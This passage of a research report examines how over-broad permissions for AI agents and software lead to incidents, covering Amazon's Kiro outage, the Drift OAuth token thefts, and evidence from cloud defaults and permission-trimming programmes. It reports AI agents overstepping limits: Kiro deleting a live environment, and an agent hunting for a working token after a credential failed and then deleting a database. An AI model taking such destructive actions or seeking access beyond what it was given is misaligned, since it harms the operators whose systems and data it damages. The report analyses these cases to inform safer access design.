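The two accounts largely agree about access. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". This delegated access would explain how an agent came to have excess permissions originally given to a person. Amazon didn't explain in its statement who assigned the engineer's role, when, or for what work.

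The dispute is mainly over whether to blame the role's broad access or Kiro's decision to delete the environment. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted it, but Gizmodo points out that the agent was the one that did. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion and returned an error message. The broad access might have gone unnoticed if Kiro had chosen a less destructive fix. Amazon's explanation therefore supports giving agents narrower access even if the agent was not at fault.

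A role without permission to delete that environment would have prevented the disruption, but it might also have prevented the repair. Deleting and rebuilding is sometimes the right way to fix a cloud system, and neither account establishes whether this job required it. If it did, the useful safeguard is having a second person review the plan. The Financial Times reported that such changes normally needed a second approval and that these had gone ahead without it. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

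AWS told CRN (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*) that by default Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action. So either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had changed the setting, but AWS did not say which in its statement. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

This case has the best evidence of organizational pressure of the four. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and tracked adoption closely. This put pressure on engineers to use Kiro, but they could have met the goal with a narrow role, and the broad role may have existed before Kiro. It is an inference that the goal made anyone careless about permissions.

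Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about a second incident, which the newspaper linked to another Amazon coding tool. Amazon publicly replied that the claim that the incident affected AWS was "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident did happen, but elsewhere in Amazon.

In March 2026 Amazon's retail business reviewed a series of outages. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that an internal document first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that someone deleted the reference before the review meeting. Amazon says that only one of the outages involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed bad advice that a tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. If so, narrowing the AI tool's permissions would have made no difference, because a person made the change. Amazon also says that its systems let the engineer's error spread further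 than it should have, which may mean that the engineer's own access was too broad.

### The tokens stolen from Drift

In the Drift case, attackers used the agent's credentials directly, and the agent itself took no harmful action. Drift is an AI chatbot that companies connect to their other systems to keep track of dealings with customers. Salesloft, a sales software company, acquired it in 2024, according to The Record. Hackread's *Cloudflare Confirms Data Breach Tied to Salesloft Drift and Salesforce* explains that the internet company Cloudflare used Drift so website visitors could contact its support team. Drift's customers had authorized it to use their Salesforce accounts, and Drift held the resulting OAuth tokens.

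Attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took Drift customers' tokens, according to the investigation summarized in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. CyberScoop notes that Salesloft has not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

Between 8 and 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the thefts, judges that the attackers mainly wanted credentials. They searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud keys, which people sometimes paste into support tickets. Permission to read support tickets can therefore expose other systems.

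Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that over 700 organizations were potentially affected. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were.

The attackers' queries show some of what the tokens allowed, although Larsen and colleagues don't list the permissions that customers had approved. One query requested up to 10,000 support cases, and another requested employees' names, phone numbers and last login times. A chatbot that passes a visitor to the support team needs to open a new case and perhaps look up the visitor, but it seems unlikely to need thousands of old cases. Narrower permissions would probably have made the theft at a company like Cloudflare much smaller, though they would have helped less where the chatbot used customer records.

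Another part of the same attack shows the benefit of granting narrow access. The attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts. According to Larsen and colleagues, they could reach only the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company.

Okta was also a Drift customer, and it avoided the breach without reducing the token's permissions. Attackers tried a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce account but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident*. This is one company's report about itself, but it is close to a natural experiment, since the same attackers used the same kind of token against the customers they breached. The restriction would not have stopped an attacker who sent requests from Drift's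 own approved systems.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, two days after the last theft in Google's timeline. Cloudflare disconnected every outside integration from Salesforce and began replacing the integrations' credentials every week. Weekly replacement shortens the life of a stolen credential, but the attackers were active at Cloudflare from 9 to 17 August, and an export can finish in well under a week. Attackers still inside the supplier's systems may be able to steal the replacement.

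Cloudflare accepted responsibility for the breach. In a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, it said that outside tools "need to be monitored and carefully scoped in what they can access". It did not explain why it had approved Drift's access, so it would be a guess to say that it was under pressure to connect the tool quickly. Revoking one supplier's tokens also left other suppliers' tokens active. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* recounts that, from late October 2025, attackers stole and used tokens from Gainsight, another application connected to Salesforce.

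### How often broad access does harm

Incidents found by searching for excess access will all involve it, so they aren't enough to establish how dangerous it is. A researcher would also need to know how many agents had the same access and did no damage.

Replit is a good example, because sharing one database was its standard arrangement and Lemkin's agent was one of many with the same access. Suppose there were 100,000 such apps (an invented figure). If ten of them lost data in a year, the yearly risk per app was 0.01%, and if 1,000 did, it was 1%. Readers couldn't tell from Lemkin's posts which rate was right. But a company with the costs in the earlier billing example, where the break-even risk was 0.21%, should limit the agent's access if the risk is 1% and not if it is 0.01%.

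Some failures never become public. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the Cost Explorer disruption, and the public learned of it about two months later because employees talked to a newspaper. A company that quietly restores a backup has no reason to tell anyone. The survey figures on incidents can't be used to count these failures, because they include incidents that didn't involve excess access.

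Publicity can also make agents look worse than people, because the news seldom covers an engineer who deletes a database by mistake but does cover an agent that deletes one and then writes an apology. Amazon told reporters it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Checking that claim would require knowing how many changes engineers and agents each made and how many of those went wrong, and Amazon's statements don't include those figures.

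Excess access that has caused no harm is even harder to count. Okta found the failed attempts to access its Salesforce account only because it checked its logs after hearing about the thefts. Crane's token had been able to delete the live database since the day he created the token, but he learned this only when an agent used it.

Even a detailed account of an incident can't show what would have happened with narrower permissions. If the token in Crane's file had worked only for web addresses, Railway would have refused the deletion. But the agent had looked for that token after another credential failed, and it might have kept looking for one that worked.

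## Before-and-after evidence on defaults and short-lived credentials

Nobody can rerun an incident with narrower permissions, but repeated measurements of many organizations come closer to a test. When a provider makes the more restrictive option easier to choose, researchers can check whether its customers behave differently afterwards. In the billing example, narrow access cost the team $2,100 and broad access cost it nothing. A restrictive default reverses this, because the team starts with narrow access and has to work to widen it.

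Most of the measurements cover how long credentials last or how easily someone can steal them. Few cover what the credentials permit.

### Keyless authentication in build pipelines

Many companies use GitHub workflows to deploy their software to a cloud provider, and each workflow has to prove its identity to the provider. In the older method, an engineer creates a key in the cloud account and pastes it into GitHub's settings, where it works until someone replaces it. With keyless authentication, GitHub gives each run a signed statement naming its repository. The workflow sends this statement to the provider, which checks the signature and whether the company has allowed that repository to use a particular role. The provider then returns a credential that soon expires, so there is no permanent key to leak.

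Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) has the best figures on how many companies use keyless authentication for GitHub workflows. It is a November study of thousands of organizations that use Datadog's monitoring and security software. Datadog searched cloud logs for sign-ins from GitHub's internet addresses and checked which credentials they used. On AWS, the share of organizations whose workflows used only keyless authentication rose from 37% in 2024 to 45% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. The shares on other clouds were much lower.

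| Cloud, 2026 | Only keyless | Both | Only long-lived keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

Azure has the smallest share of organizations that use only keyless authentication, but 57% of its organizations use it somewhere, compared with 35% on Google Cloud. Adopting keyless authentication evidently doesn't make organizations remove their old keys. The "both" column covers very different situations, though, since it also includes any organization with 200 keyless workflows and one forgotten key.

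In 2024, according to Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2025), 58% of organizations on AWS used keyless authentication and 63% used long-lived keys, so 21% must have used both and 42% only keys. By 2026 the keys-only group had fallen to 24%, while the group using both was still about the same size. Organizations may be using both temporarily while they phase out keys, or the same ones may have kept using both. Datadog doesn't say that it followed the same organizations from year to year, so some of the improvement may come from new customers that never had keys.

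Counting workflows instead of organizations gives a much less encouraging result. In *80% of GitHub Repos Still Use Static AWS Credentials in 2026*, TrustFix (2026) scanned 54,767 public workflows that connect to AWS and found that 19.2% used keyless authentication. The 80% in the title is a share of workflows, not repositories. TrustFix read the workflow files, some of which may belong to abandoned projects, while Datadog counted only sign-ins that took place.

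The rise on AWS shows that many companies will do a one-off job to get rid of keys. One likely reason is that nobody has to work out which permissions the workflow needs, because an engineer can give the new role the old key's permissions and everything keeps working. The rise doesn't test the effect of defaults, since Datadog reports no change in what AWS or GitHub sets up automatically.

For the same reason, the switch may leave a workflow with as much access as before. Datadog writes that these pipelines usually have broad permissions to deploy software, but it did not measure whether companies narrowed them when they dropped the keys. If a workflow runs five times a day and each credential lasts an hour, a valid credential exists for at most five hours a day instead of 24. But the workflow can still take on its role at any hour, so its standing privilege is unchanged, whereas just-in-time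 access would reduce it.

Keyless authentication also gives little protection against an attacker who can run code inside the workflow. Datadog describes a bot, hackerbot-claw, that spent 10 days in 2026 looking for vulnerable workflows in major open-source projects. It ran code in most of its targets and took over one repository completely. Datadog also notes that the Shai-Hulud malware family collects short-lived cloud credentials as well as permanent ones.

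Companies could probably switch AI agents to short-lived credentials too, because they can shorten a credential's life without predicting what the agent will do.

### Keys that stay in place

As workflows on AWS moved away from keys, the remaining keys got older. Datadog found that among AWS accounts with keys, the share with at least one over three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. On Google Cloud, the share rose from about 17% to 29%. On Azure, it peaked at about 17% in 2024 and fell to about 13%.

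These are shares of the accounts that still have keys, so they can rise even if no company has more old keys than before. For example, a company might have 100 such accounts, 20 of them with old keys. If it improves its security by moving 33 of the other 80 to keyless authentication, the share with old keys rises from 20% to about 30% (20 of 67).

That can't be the whole explanation, because companies are still creating keys. In 2026, 43% of AWS accounts with keys had one created in the past year, so about 57% had only older ones. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) and a Datadog press release (2025) give the equivalent figures for the two previous years.

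| Accounts whose key is over a year old | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 60% | 59% | 57% |
| Google Cloud | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Azure | 46% | 40% | 34% |

On AWS, the share of keys more than a year old has hardly changed, while the share more than three years old has grown. Companies keep creating new keys without removing the oldest ones.

Azure's improvement is also ambiguous. Two thirds of its applications with keys had a key created in the past year. Companies may be replacing Azure keys more often, or they may be registering so many new applications that old keys make up a smaller share. The younger keys don't mean that companies have stopped relying on long-lived keys, since 95% of the organizations in the workflow study still used them on Azure.

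Many old keys seem to serve no purpose. In 2024, over half of the AWS accounts with a key more than a year old had not used their credentials for 90 days. Deleting such a key would probably affect nobody, but someone has to notice it and make sure that no yearly job depends on it. Datadog describes long-lived keys as technical debt that companies find hard to migrate away from. Engineers who inherit an old key have to find out what uses it, but they can avoid this work in new workflows by not creating a key.

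### Keys that come with AI services

Cloud providers also sell access to AI models, and they differ in how a customer's software signs in. More than a fifth of the organizations in Datadog's 2026 study used such a service. Azure's service comes with long-lived keys created and enabled by default, and 97% of organizations keep that default. Nearly half of the organizations that use Google's Gemini have long-lived Gemini keys. For Amazon's Bedrock, 17% of organizations use Bedrock's own long-lived keys.

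One would expect this pattern if customers mostly accept whatever the provider sets up. But the Azure figure counts organizations where keys are available, whether or not any software uses them, while the Gemini and Bedrock figures count organizations that use keys. The Azure figure would still be 97% if most customers ignored their automatic keys and signed in another way. An unused key is still a risk, because anyone who can view it can copy it.

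The 17% figure for Bedrock may also understate the use of permanent credentials. Software can call Bedrock with an ordinary AWS access key, which is just as permanent as a Bedrock key, and the figure would not include those keys.

Even with identical measures, comparing three companies' customers couldn't isolate the effect of a default, because the customers might choose differently whatever the default was. Gemini may attract small teams that want to try a model in an afternoon, while Bedrock may attract companies whose software already runs under AWS roles. If Microsoft stopped creating keys automatically for new customers, comparing them with customers who had signed up a month earlier would be a better test, but Datadog reports no such change.

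Datadog says criminals steal these keys to resell access to the models. A thief whose stolen key can only call a model might run up an enormous bill without exposing the customer database. The problem is therefore how long the keys last, more than how much access they give.

### GitHub's read-only workflow token

GitHub changed the default permissions of workflow tokens, which are temporary and separate from any cloud credential. These tokens originally had write access to their own repositories by default. In April 2021, GitHub let owners choose a read-only token but kept write access as the default (GitHub, 2021). In February 2023, it made read-only the default for new accounts and repositories because the old setting was "too permissive" (GitHub, 2023).

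The change did not alter existing settings, and it probably reached companies slowly. A hobbyist's new repository got the read-only token immediately, but a repository created in an organization inherits that organization's setting, and a new organization inherits the setting of its parent enterprise. A company that joined GitHub in 2019 and never changed the setting would therefore still have given workflows write access in repositories it created in 2024.

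In June 2023, GitHub gave a reason for leaving old projects alone. Many workflows still had write access they didn't need, but switching them to read-only could break some that "just work". GitHub released a tool that monitors a workflow's requests and recommends the minimum permissions. The tool can miss a permission that the workflow needs only when some step fails, so developers may have to combine results from several runs.

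No published study appears to have measured how many new repositories kept the read-only setting, and outsiders would find it hard to measure. *Action Required* (Kubo, Kanei and colleagues, 2026) examined 338,812 public repositories but had to leave out anything owners choose on a settings page, because public data doesn't show those choices. GitHub could find out from its own records by comparing repositories created just before and just after the change.

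The nearest later measurement is in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, where Huang and Lin compared the same 18,938 workflows in December 2022 and September 2024. The share that declared no permissions, and so relied on the repository's setting, fell from 84.7% to 74.9%. All the projects dated from before 2023, so the new default did not apply to them automatically. The result therefore mostly shows what developers do when they have to choose a safer option themselves. About a quarter of these workflows declared their permissions nearly three and a half years after GitHub introduced the option.

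Those projects were also better maintained than most. Each had at least 100 stars and recent activity, and Huang and Lin dropped workflows that had disappeared by 2024. Uptake among neglected projects was probably lower. But some workflows without a declaration may have had read-only tokens because the owner had changed the repository's setting.

Declaring permissions usually narrows the token's access. Moazen and colleagues explain that once a developer declares any permission, GitHub sets all the undeclared ones to none, which is also a restrictive default. But a developer can also declare write access to everything, and Huang and Lin did not report how many did. They did find that only 9.5% of workflows set permissions separately for each job, as GitHub recommends, up from 6.3%.

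Kubo and colleagues offer some explanation of why optional protections spread slowly. They studied five other security practices for workflows and found that between 0.6% and 52.9% of the relevant repositories followed each one. They also surveyed 102 developers. Depending on the practice, between 21% and 72% of those who had not adopted it didn't know about it, and 25% cited the work of maintaining it. Only 5.7% of the developers they invited gave usable answers, and people who answer a security survey probably know more about security than those who don't. None of the five practices concerned permissions, but developers may plausibly leave permission settings alone for the same reason, that they don't know about the option, and a default applies whether or not they know about it.

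*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* similarly concludes that the platform's design shapes workflows more than best-practice advice does. It infers this from the contents of developers' files, without observing a change in the design. When Kubo and colleagues sent GitHub their results, the company replied that it was moving towards stronger default protections instead of relying on each developer's effort.

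### Defaults for cloud storage and virtual machines

In April 2023, AWS began blocking public access to new storage buckets (containers for files) by default. According to Datadog's 2024 study, the share of buckets with such a block rose from 73% to 79% over the following year or so, but the share that anyone on the internet could read barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%. The new default may have mostly protected buckets that nobody was going to make public, though it could still prevent a later mistake.

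On Azure, where Microsoft made a similar change in November 2023, the share of containers that were public fell from 5% to 2.6%. This is a larger improvement than on AWS, but adding many private containers would lower the percentage even if every public one stayed public. Datadog concludes that secure defaults are "extremely powerful", and the Azure figures support this better than the AWS figures do.

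The effect of a default for new resources also depends on how quickly companies replace old ones, and they can keep a storage bucket for decades. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that the spread of public access blocks had levelled off by 2025 and points out that AWS's change does not cover buckets created before April 2023.

A protection for AWS virtual machines gives a clearer comparison of old and new. Programs on these machines get temporary credentials from an internal service, and attackers can sometimes trick a website on the machine into passing those credentials on. AWS offers a safer version of the service, IMDSv2, but owners have to require its use. As of September 2022, Datadog Security Labs estimated that as many as 93% of machines did not require it. AWS then made IMDSv2 the default for one popular operating system,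 and in March 2024 let customers make it the default for all new machines in a region.

Organizations required the safer version on an average of 25% of their machines in 2023 and 47% in 2024. Among machines less than two weeks old, 42% required it, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Awareness had also grown, so the defaults can't explain the whole increase. Most new machines still didn't require the safer version, probably because many used other operating systems or ran in regions where nobody had changed the setting.

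Most machines that still allowed the less safe version didn't seem to need it. In the two weeks before the 2024 study, 70% of machines had used only the safer version, but just 32% required it, so owners could apparently have required it on another 38% without breaking anything. They may not have known this, or may not have thought it worth an afternoon to check. Either way, requiring the safer version by default would have protected those machines without disrupting anyone's work.

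These settings make credentials or data harder to steal but do not change what a program may do. Datadog's only example of a default that affects permissions comes from Google Cloud, where virtual machines can run under a default service account with broad access. In 2024, 13% of machines could edit almost everything in their project this way, and another 20% could read all its stored files. Together they made up 33% of machines, down from 37% a year earlier. The grants were automatic unless customers switched them off. The four-point fall is consistent with slow change where broad access remains the easy option, although different settings on different clouds make a poor control group.

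### Google's warnings to app developers

A company can also leave the default alone and tell people that they seem to be asking for too much. Google tried this with the developers of Android apps, which need permissions to use things like a phone's camera or contacts. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that used each app's description, and data on which apps users browse together, to find 150 to 200 apps with similar functions. If an app requested a permission that fewer than 1% (later 3%) of these peers used, the developer saw a warning in a test report before publishing. The warning, which developers could ignore, also mentioned that users prefer apps with fewer permissions.

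Between August 2017 and February 2019, Google warned the developers of 19,215 apps about 28,446 permissions. Developers then removed at least one permission from 11,289 of the apps (59%), but they removed only 5,725 (20%) of the permissions in the warnings. Even if each of those 5,725 came from a different app, about half of the 11,289 apps must have lost only permissions that the warnings did not mention.

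Peddinti and colleagues suggest that a warning about one permission led developers to reconsider the others. That is plausible, but developers also remove permissions for unrelated reasons, such as an update to a code library. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers looked at two groups of apps that received no warning.

| Group | Apps that removed a permission | Permissions removed per app |
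|---|---|---|
| Warned | 59% | 2.7 |
| Unusual permissions, no warning | 45% | 1.7 |
| No unusual permissions | 9% | 0.3 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison because its apps, about 12,000 of them, would have triggered a warning, but their developers did not receive the test report. Most of the removals in the warned group might have happened without the warning. The warning could explain a difference of 14 percentage points, or one extra permission per app.

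Google did not assign developers to the groups at random. Developers who submit their apps for testing before release may be more careful than those who don't. If so, they would remove more permissions even without a warning, and the true effect is smaller than 14 points. Peddinti and colleagues also report that warned developers removed 60,993 permissions from their other apps, but give no comparison group for that figure.

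Developers removed 65% of the flagged requests to list the accounts on a phone, but only 7% of those to use the camera. Some of the apps presumably needed a camera even though their peers didn't. About half of the removals took more than three months, since developers had to release a new version first.

Removing a permission reduces what the program can do, whereas shortening a credential's lifetime does not. Most of the developers worked outside Google, so the study tested persuasion rather than company policy. They also had a commercial reason to respond to the warning, because an app with fewer permissions might attract more users. A team that runs an internal agent lacks that commercial incentive, though its manager may ask about the warning.

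Comparing agents with their peers would be harder than comparing apps, because two agents with the same description may do very different work from one day to the next. The method also depends on most peers not requesting more access than they need. Peddinti and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect an unnecessary permission that nearly every similar app requests. In one of Microsoft's studies of cloud permissions, more than half of all identities had every available permission. In a company like that, an agent with full administrator rights would look normal.

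## Company programmes that removed access already granted

A restrictive default mostly affects new accounts, and a warning leaves the decision to the developer. To reduce the access existing software has, a company has to remove permissions and repair whatever stops working. Microsoft has done this across its own business, and a few other companies have automated parts of the work. Most of these companies report how much access they removed but not how much they started with.

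### Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Trims Cloud Cyberattack Surface in Security Push* says the programme followed a couple of major intrusions, and Microsoft links some of its improvements to a 2023 attack on the company by the group Storm-0558. In March 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, made recommendations about Microsoft's security culture. In May the chief executive, Satya Nadella, made security the company's top priority.

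The programme used the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers according to Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024), and 35,000 according to its *Securing our future* (2025). These engineers also worked on networks, logging, encryption keys and much else, so removing permissions took far less work than these figures suggest.

One part of the programme narrowed what Microsoft's own applications could do with customers' data. Suppose one application stores customers' documents and a second needs to read some of them. If the second can fetch documents without showing which user it is acting for, it can in effect act as any user, and so can anyone who steals its credential. Microsoft calls this high-privilege access. Naresh Kannan, one of the company's deputy chief information security officers, wrote in *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* that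 by July 2025 Microsoft had removed more than 1,000 high-privilege "scenarios" from Microsoft 365, its office software suite, with the help of over 200 engineers.

The engineers first reviewed every Microsoft 365 application and its connections to the services that hold data. They then retired the old authentication protocols that had allowed access without a user. Finally, they enforced newer protocols that limit each connection to what it needs, and in many cases they also had to redesign the software. For example, an application that reads certain SharePoint sites (shared spaces for a team's files) now gets the Sites.Selected permission, which covers only those sites, instead of Sites.Read.All, which covers every site.

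Retiring the old protocols probably did a lot to make the change last. As long as a broad option still works, a team in a hurry can go back to it, as GitHub's users can with classic tokens. Kannan adds that Microsoft now monitors its applications for high-privilege access, but he doesn't report how much of it has reappeared.

He also doesn't define a scenario or say how many there were at the start. In November 2025 Microsoft reported that its programme to reduce high privilege was 78% complete. If the 78% were a share of the same scenarios, and the count had stayed near 1,000, the total would be about 1,300. But Microsoft also wrote that it was moving "thousands of applications" to narrower access, which is hard to reconcile with 1,300 scenarios. The two figures probably count different things, and the 78% may be a share of planned work rather than of excess access.

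Kannan doesn't report how long the 200 engineers worked, so the cost per scenario is unknown. If they had worked full-time for three months (an invented figure), each scenario would have taken about 100 hours, or $10,000 at the rate in the billing example. Scoping the billing agent before launch took six hours. Microsoft had good reason to pay much more, because these applications held many organizations' documents and a breach could have cost far more than $1 million. A company with a few hundred minor agents might not find redesign worthwhile at $10,000 per scenario.

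### Deleting unused applications

Microsoft also deleted unused applications, which are registrations in its identity system that can each hold permissions and credentials. By September 2024 it had reviewed all the tenants (separate directories of accounts and applications) that its staff used for production and office work, and had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants. In November 2025 Microsoft reported removing another 83,000 applications, and its *Securing our future* (2026) gives a figure of 1.4 million in July 2026.

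If 1.4 million is a running total, one clean-up was not enough, because Microsoft removed about 670,000 of these applications after it had already gone through all its production and office tenants once. Some may have fallen out of use after the first clean-up, and Microsoft may have searched more places or applied a stricter definition of "unused".

Microsoft doesn't report how many applications it had at the start, how many new ones its staff created, or what the deleted ones could do. It would have removed 70% of its applications if it began with 2 million, but only 10% if it began with 14 million. Many of the deleted applications may have had little access, since people often register one for a quick test and give it almost no permissions. The deletions reduced the number of identities an attacker could use, but they did not narrow the access of any application that remained.

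Deleting an unused application is much easier than narrowing the access of one that people depend on. That may explain why Microsoft has deleted 1.4 million unused applications but reports removing far fewer high-privilege scenarios (more than 1,000).

### What changed for managers and engineers

At the same time, Microsoft made security part of every employee's performance review and tied senior leaders' pay to it. Those leaders began reviewing the programme's progress weekly, and the board received quarterly updates. Each engineering division got a deputy security chief, and dashboards showed which teams were behind.

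In the billing example, the team granted broad access because it bore only a tenth of any loss. A manager who has to explain a team's unused applications at a review bears more of the consequences of leaving them in place, even if nothing ever goes wrong. Microsoft also tried to reduce the work involved. It wrote that developers tend to work around a security requirement that slows them down, so each new standard should also save them time. Ilya Grebnov, another deputy security chief, wrote on the Microsoft security blog that more than 450 services in one division share a platform, so a security change to the platform reaches all of them without a separate project for each.

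Nobody can tell which of these changes mattered most, because Microsoft introduced them within about a year and applied them to everyone. If it had first tied pay to security in only half of its divisions, it could have compared how many permissions each half removed. It reports instead that engineers' sentiment about security rose nine points from early 2024, which measures attitudes rather than permissions removed.

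All the figures come from Microsoft, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them. Microsoft sells identity software and recommends the same practices to its customers, so it benefits from reporting success. Still, it can count deleted applications from its own records, and it has been fairly open about unfinished work. The *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) described five of the programme's 28 objectives as nearly complete. The *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three that had reached their target and three more that were close. Microsoft expects never to reach 100% on many of its standards, because the amount of work keeps changing as it makes progress.

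### Automatic trimming at Netflix

Microsoft's engineers had to understand each connection before they could narrow it. Netflix's security team avoided much of this work by building Repokid, a program that checks usage records and removes unused permissions from applications on Amazon's cloud, AWS. Travis McPeak, one of its main developers, explained how it works in *Interview with Travis McPeak* (Farrow, 2018).

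When a developer at Netflix creates an application, it automatically gets its own role with a default set of mostly harmless permissions. Unusual or dangerous permissions need a manual review. Netflix then collects AWS's records of what the application uses. After a set period, Netflix's tool Repokid writes a new policy (the list of what a role may do) that keeps the permissions the application has used and drops the rest. If this breaks the application, the security team can restore the earlier policy by pressing a button.

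A developer who needs a permission back only has to have a quick conversation with the security team. The team can be generous because Repokid will remove the permission again if the application doesn't use it. Nobody at Netflix has to notice excess access for it to be removed, which matters because the field studies repeatedly found that people noticed missing access at once but hardly ever noticed excess access. An application that nobody uses any more eventually loses all its permissions, even if its owner has left.

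Repokid would break applications that need a permission only occasionally, so Netflix excludes them and reviews them by hand. McPeak said there were relatively few such applications, but did not give a number.

According to its published description, Netflix's *Repokid* removes a role's access to a cloud service only if the role doesn't use that service at all. A program that only reads files from Amazon's storage service could therefore keep permission to delete them. The tool also edits only the policies written into a role itself, not policies that several roles share. When Farrow interviewed McPeak, the team was just starting to limit which files and folders an application could reach. McPeak's statement in the interview that the approach "eventually generates perfect least-privilege policies" is therefore too strong.

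McPeak later wrote about Repokid for Ermetic, a security company he was advising. In that post, reprinted by Security Boulevard as *Least Privilege, Automated and Gift Wrapped for You* (2021), he warned that AWS's activity logs leave out many actions, so a policy built only from them may lack vital permissions. Neither account gives the number of permissions Netflix had before and after using Repokid, or how often an application broke. They are good evidence that a large company could run such a system, but they don't show how much access it removed.

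### The AWS experiment

Researchers at AWS did measure the reduction. D’Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, built a program that takes a policy $P$ and a log of the requests $R$ that it allowed, and writes a narrower policy $P'$ such that

$$R \subseteq \text{Granted}(P') \subseteq \text{Granted}(P).$$

The new policy must allow everything in the log and nothing that the old one refused. The program looks for the narrowest such policy that keeps the original's structure, so that a person can still read it and see what changed.

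Keeping the structure also stops the program from fitting the log too closely. In the paper's example, teaching assistants download students' work from a shared store. A policy that allowed only the files they had already opened would block next week's homework. The program instead allows the whole folder for the term, including files that nobody has opened yet.

D'Antoni and colleagues tried the program on 11 real roles from four AWS accounts that co-workers had volunteered, using three months of logs for each role. It removed an average of 76% of the actions a role allowed, and the largest reduction was 99%. The paper gives the smallest as 50%, but its table shows one role that went from seven actions to four, which is 43%. Together, the 11 roles went from 1,278 allowed actions to 67, a reduction of 95%. The total fell by more than the average because one role had 726 of those actions,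 and the program cut it to 20.

These percentages mostly measure how broad the roles were to begin with, since any programme that removes every permission that doesn't appear in a log will produce a large reduction. To test whether the narrower roles still work, D'Antoni and colleagues built policies from the first part of each log and checked them against the whole log. Every policy built from the first half allowed every request, but one built from only the first tenth allowed just 62% of them. The early entries for such roles often recorded setup, and the regular work came later.

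A company that removes access too early could therefore break a working program. Even the successful test covered only three months, so it could have missed a job that runs once a year. D'Antoni and colleagues also did not report putting the new policies into use, where people doing their work would have discovered any mistakes.

They also tried the opposite approach, which lists unused permissions and blocks them. The first version blocked every action for all six roles in the test, because the unused actions belonged to different cloud services and the only pattern that matched all their names also matched every other name. A team that applied this version without checking it would have shut down all six roles. After a correction, the approach removed an average of 57% of the roles' allowed actions.

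AWS's IAM Access Analyzer makes similar recommendations. It helps customers delete unused roles and keys, and proposes a narrower policy based on recent activity. In its announcement, AWS (2024) describes these features as steps towards least privilege, which is a product claim and not a measured result.

### Google's recommendations

Google Cloud has offered a similar service since 2019. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, it compares the permissions in an account's role with those the account used in the past 90 days, then suggests removing the role or replacing it with one that has fewer permissions. It also predicts which unused permissions the account will need. If many people who use permissions A and B also use C, the service will suggest letting someone who has used only A and B keep C. This should prevent some breakages, but it also leaves more unused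 access in place.

The customer decides whether to apply each recommendation. Replacing a broad role with one of Google's ready-made roles takes little upkeep but may leave many unused permissions. A custom role matches the access needed more closely, but the customer has to maintain it. Google Cloud warns that it cannot guarantee a recommendation will never block access somebody needs.

Veolia, a French resource management company with about 87,000 Google Cloud projects, removed 1.2 million permissions from more than 1,000 user and service accounts in a single clean-up, according to Yadav and Zhang (2020) in *Achieve least privilege with less effort using IAM Recommender*. That is about 1,200 per account. One broad role can include a very large number of permissions, so replacing a single role on each account might account for the total. Veolia's statement doesn't include the number of permissions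 it had at the start, or separate figures for accounts used by people and by software.

Google's later account also made the result sound larger. *Enforcing least privilege by bulk-applying IAM recommendations* (Sytsma and Mishra, 2021) describes the 1.2 million as "millions of permissions", removed "with no adverse effects". It doesn't explain how Veolia checked for adverse effects, or for how long. Sytsma and Mishra's own demonstration reduced the number of outstanding recommendations in a test project from 483 to 0. That doesn't show how much access was removed, because applying every recommendation leaves none outstanding, however many permissions it removes.

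Uber cleans up access every day by removing Editor roles, which are among the broadest Google offers. A program estimates the risk of each removal and either carries it out or passes it to a person, and Uber keeps a record of every change. Daily removals should stop leftover access from building up again, as it could after a one-off clean-up, but Uber says only that Google's service helped it identify "a significant number" of unneeded permissions.

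### Removing permissions that people still use

The clearest before-and-after counts come from Motive, where Pankaj Moolrajani led security engineering. *Identifying & Reducing Permission Explosion in AWS* (Moolrajani, 2023) describes how the company grew from 50 engineers who worked on everything to 500 who worked in specific areas, but kept using the same broad roles. One role, apparently for testers, had 763 permissions. Motive cut this to 618 by removing permissions for kinds of cloud resource that nobody in the role used, then to 476 by removing the other unused permissions, and then to 286 by removing rarely used ones.

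The total reduction was 63%, but two fifths of the removed permissions were ones that somebody had used. To decide which to remove, Moolrajani scored each permission as

$$\frac{\text{median days used}}{\text{days in the period}} \times \frac{\text{people who used it}}{\text{people in the role}}.$$

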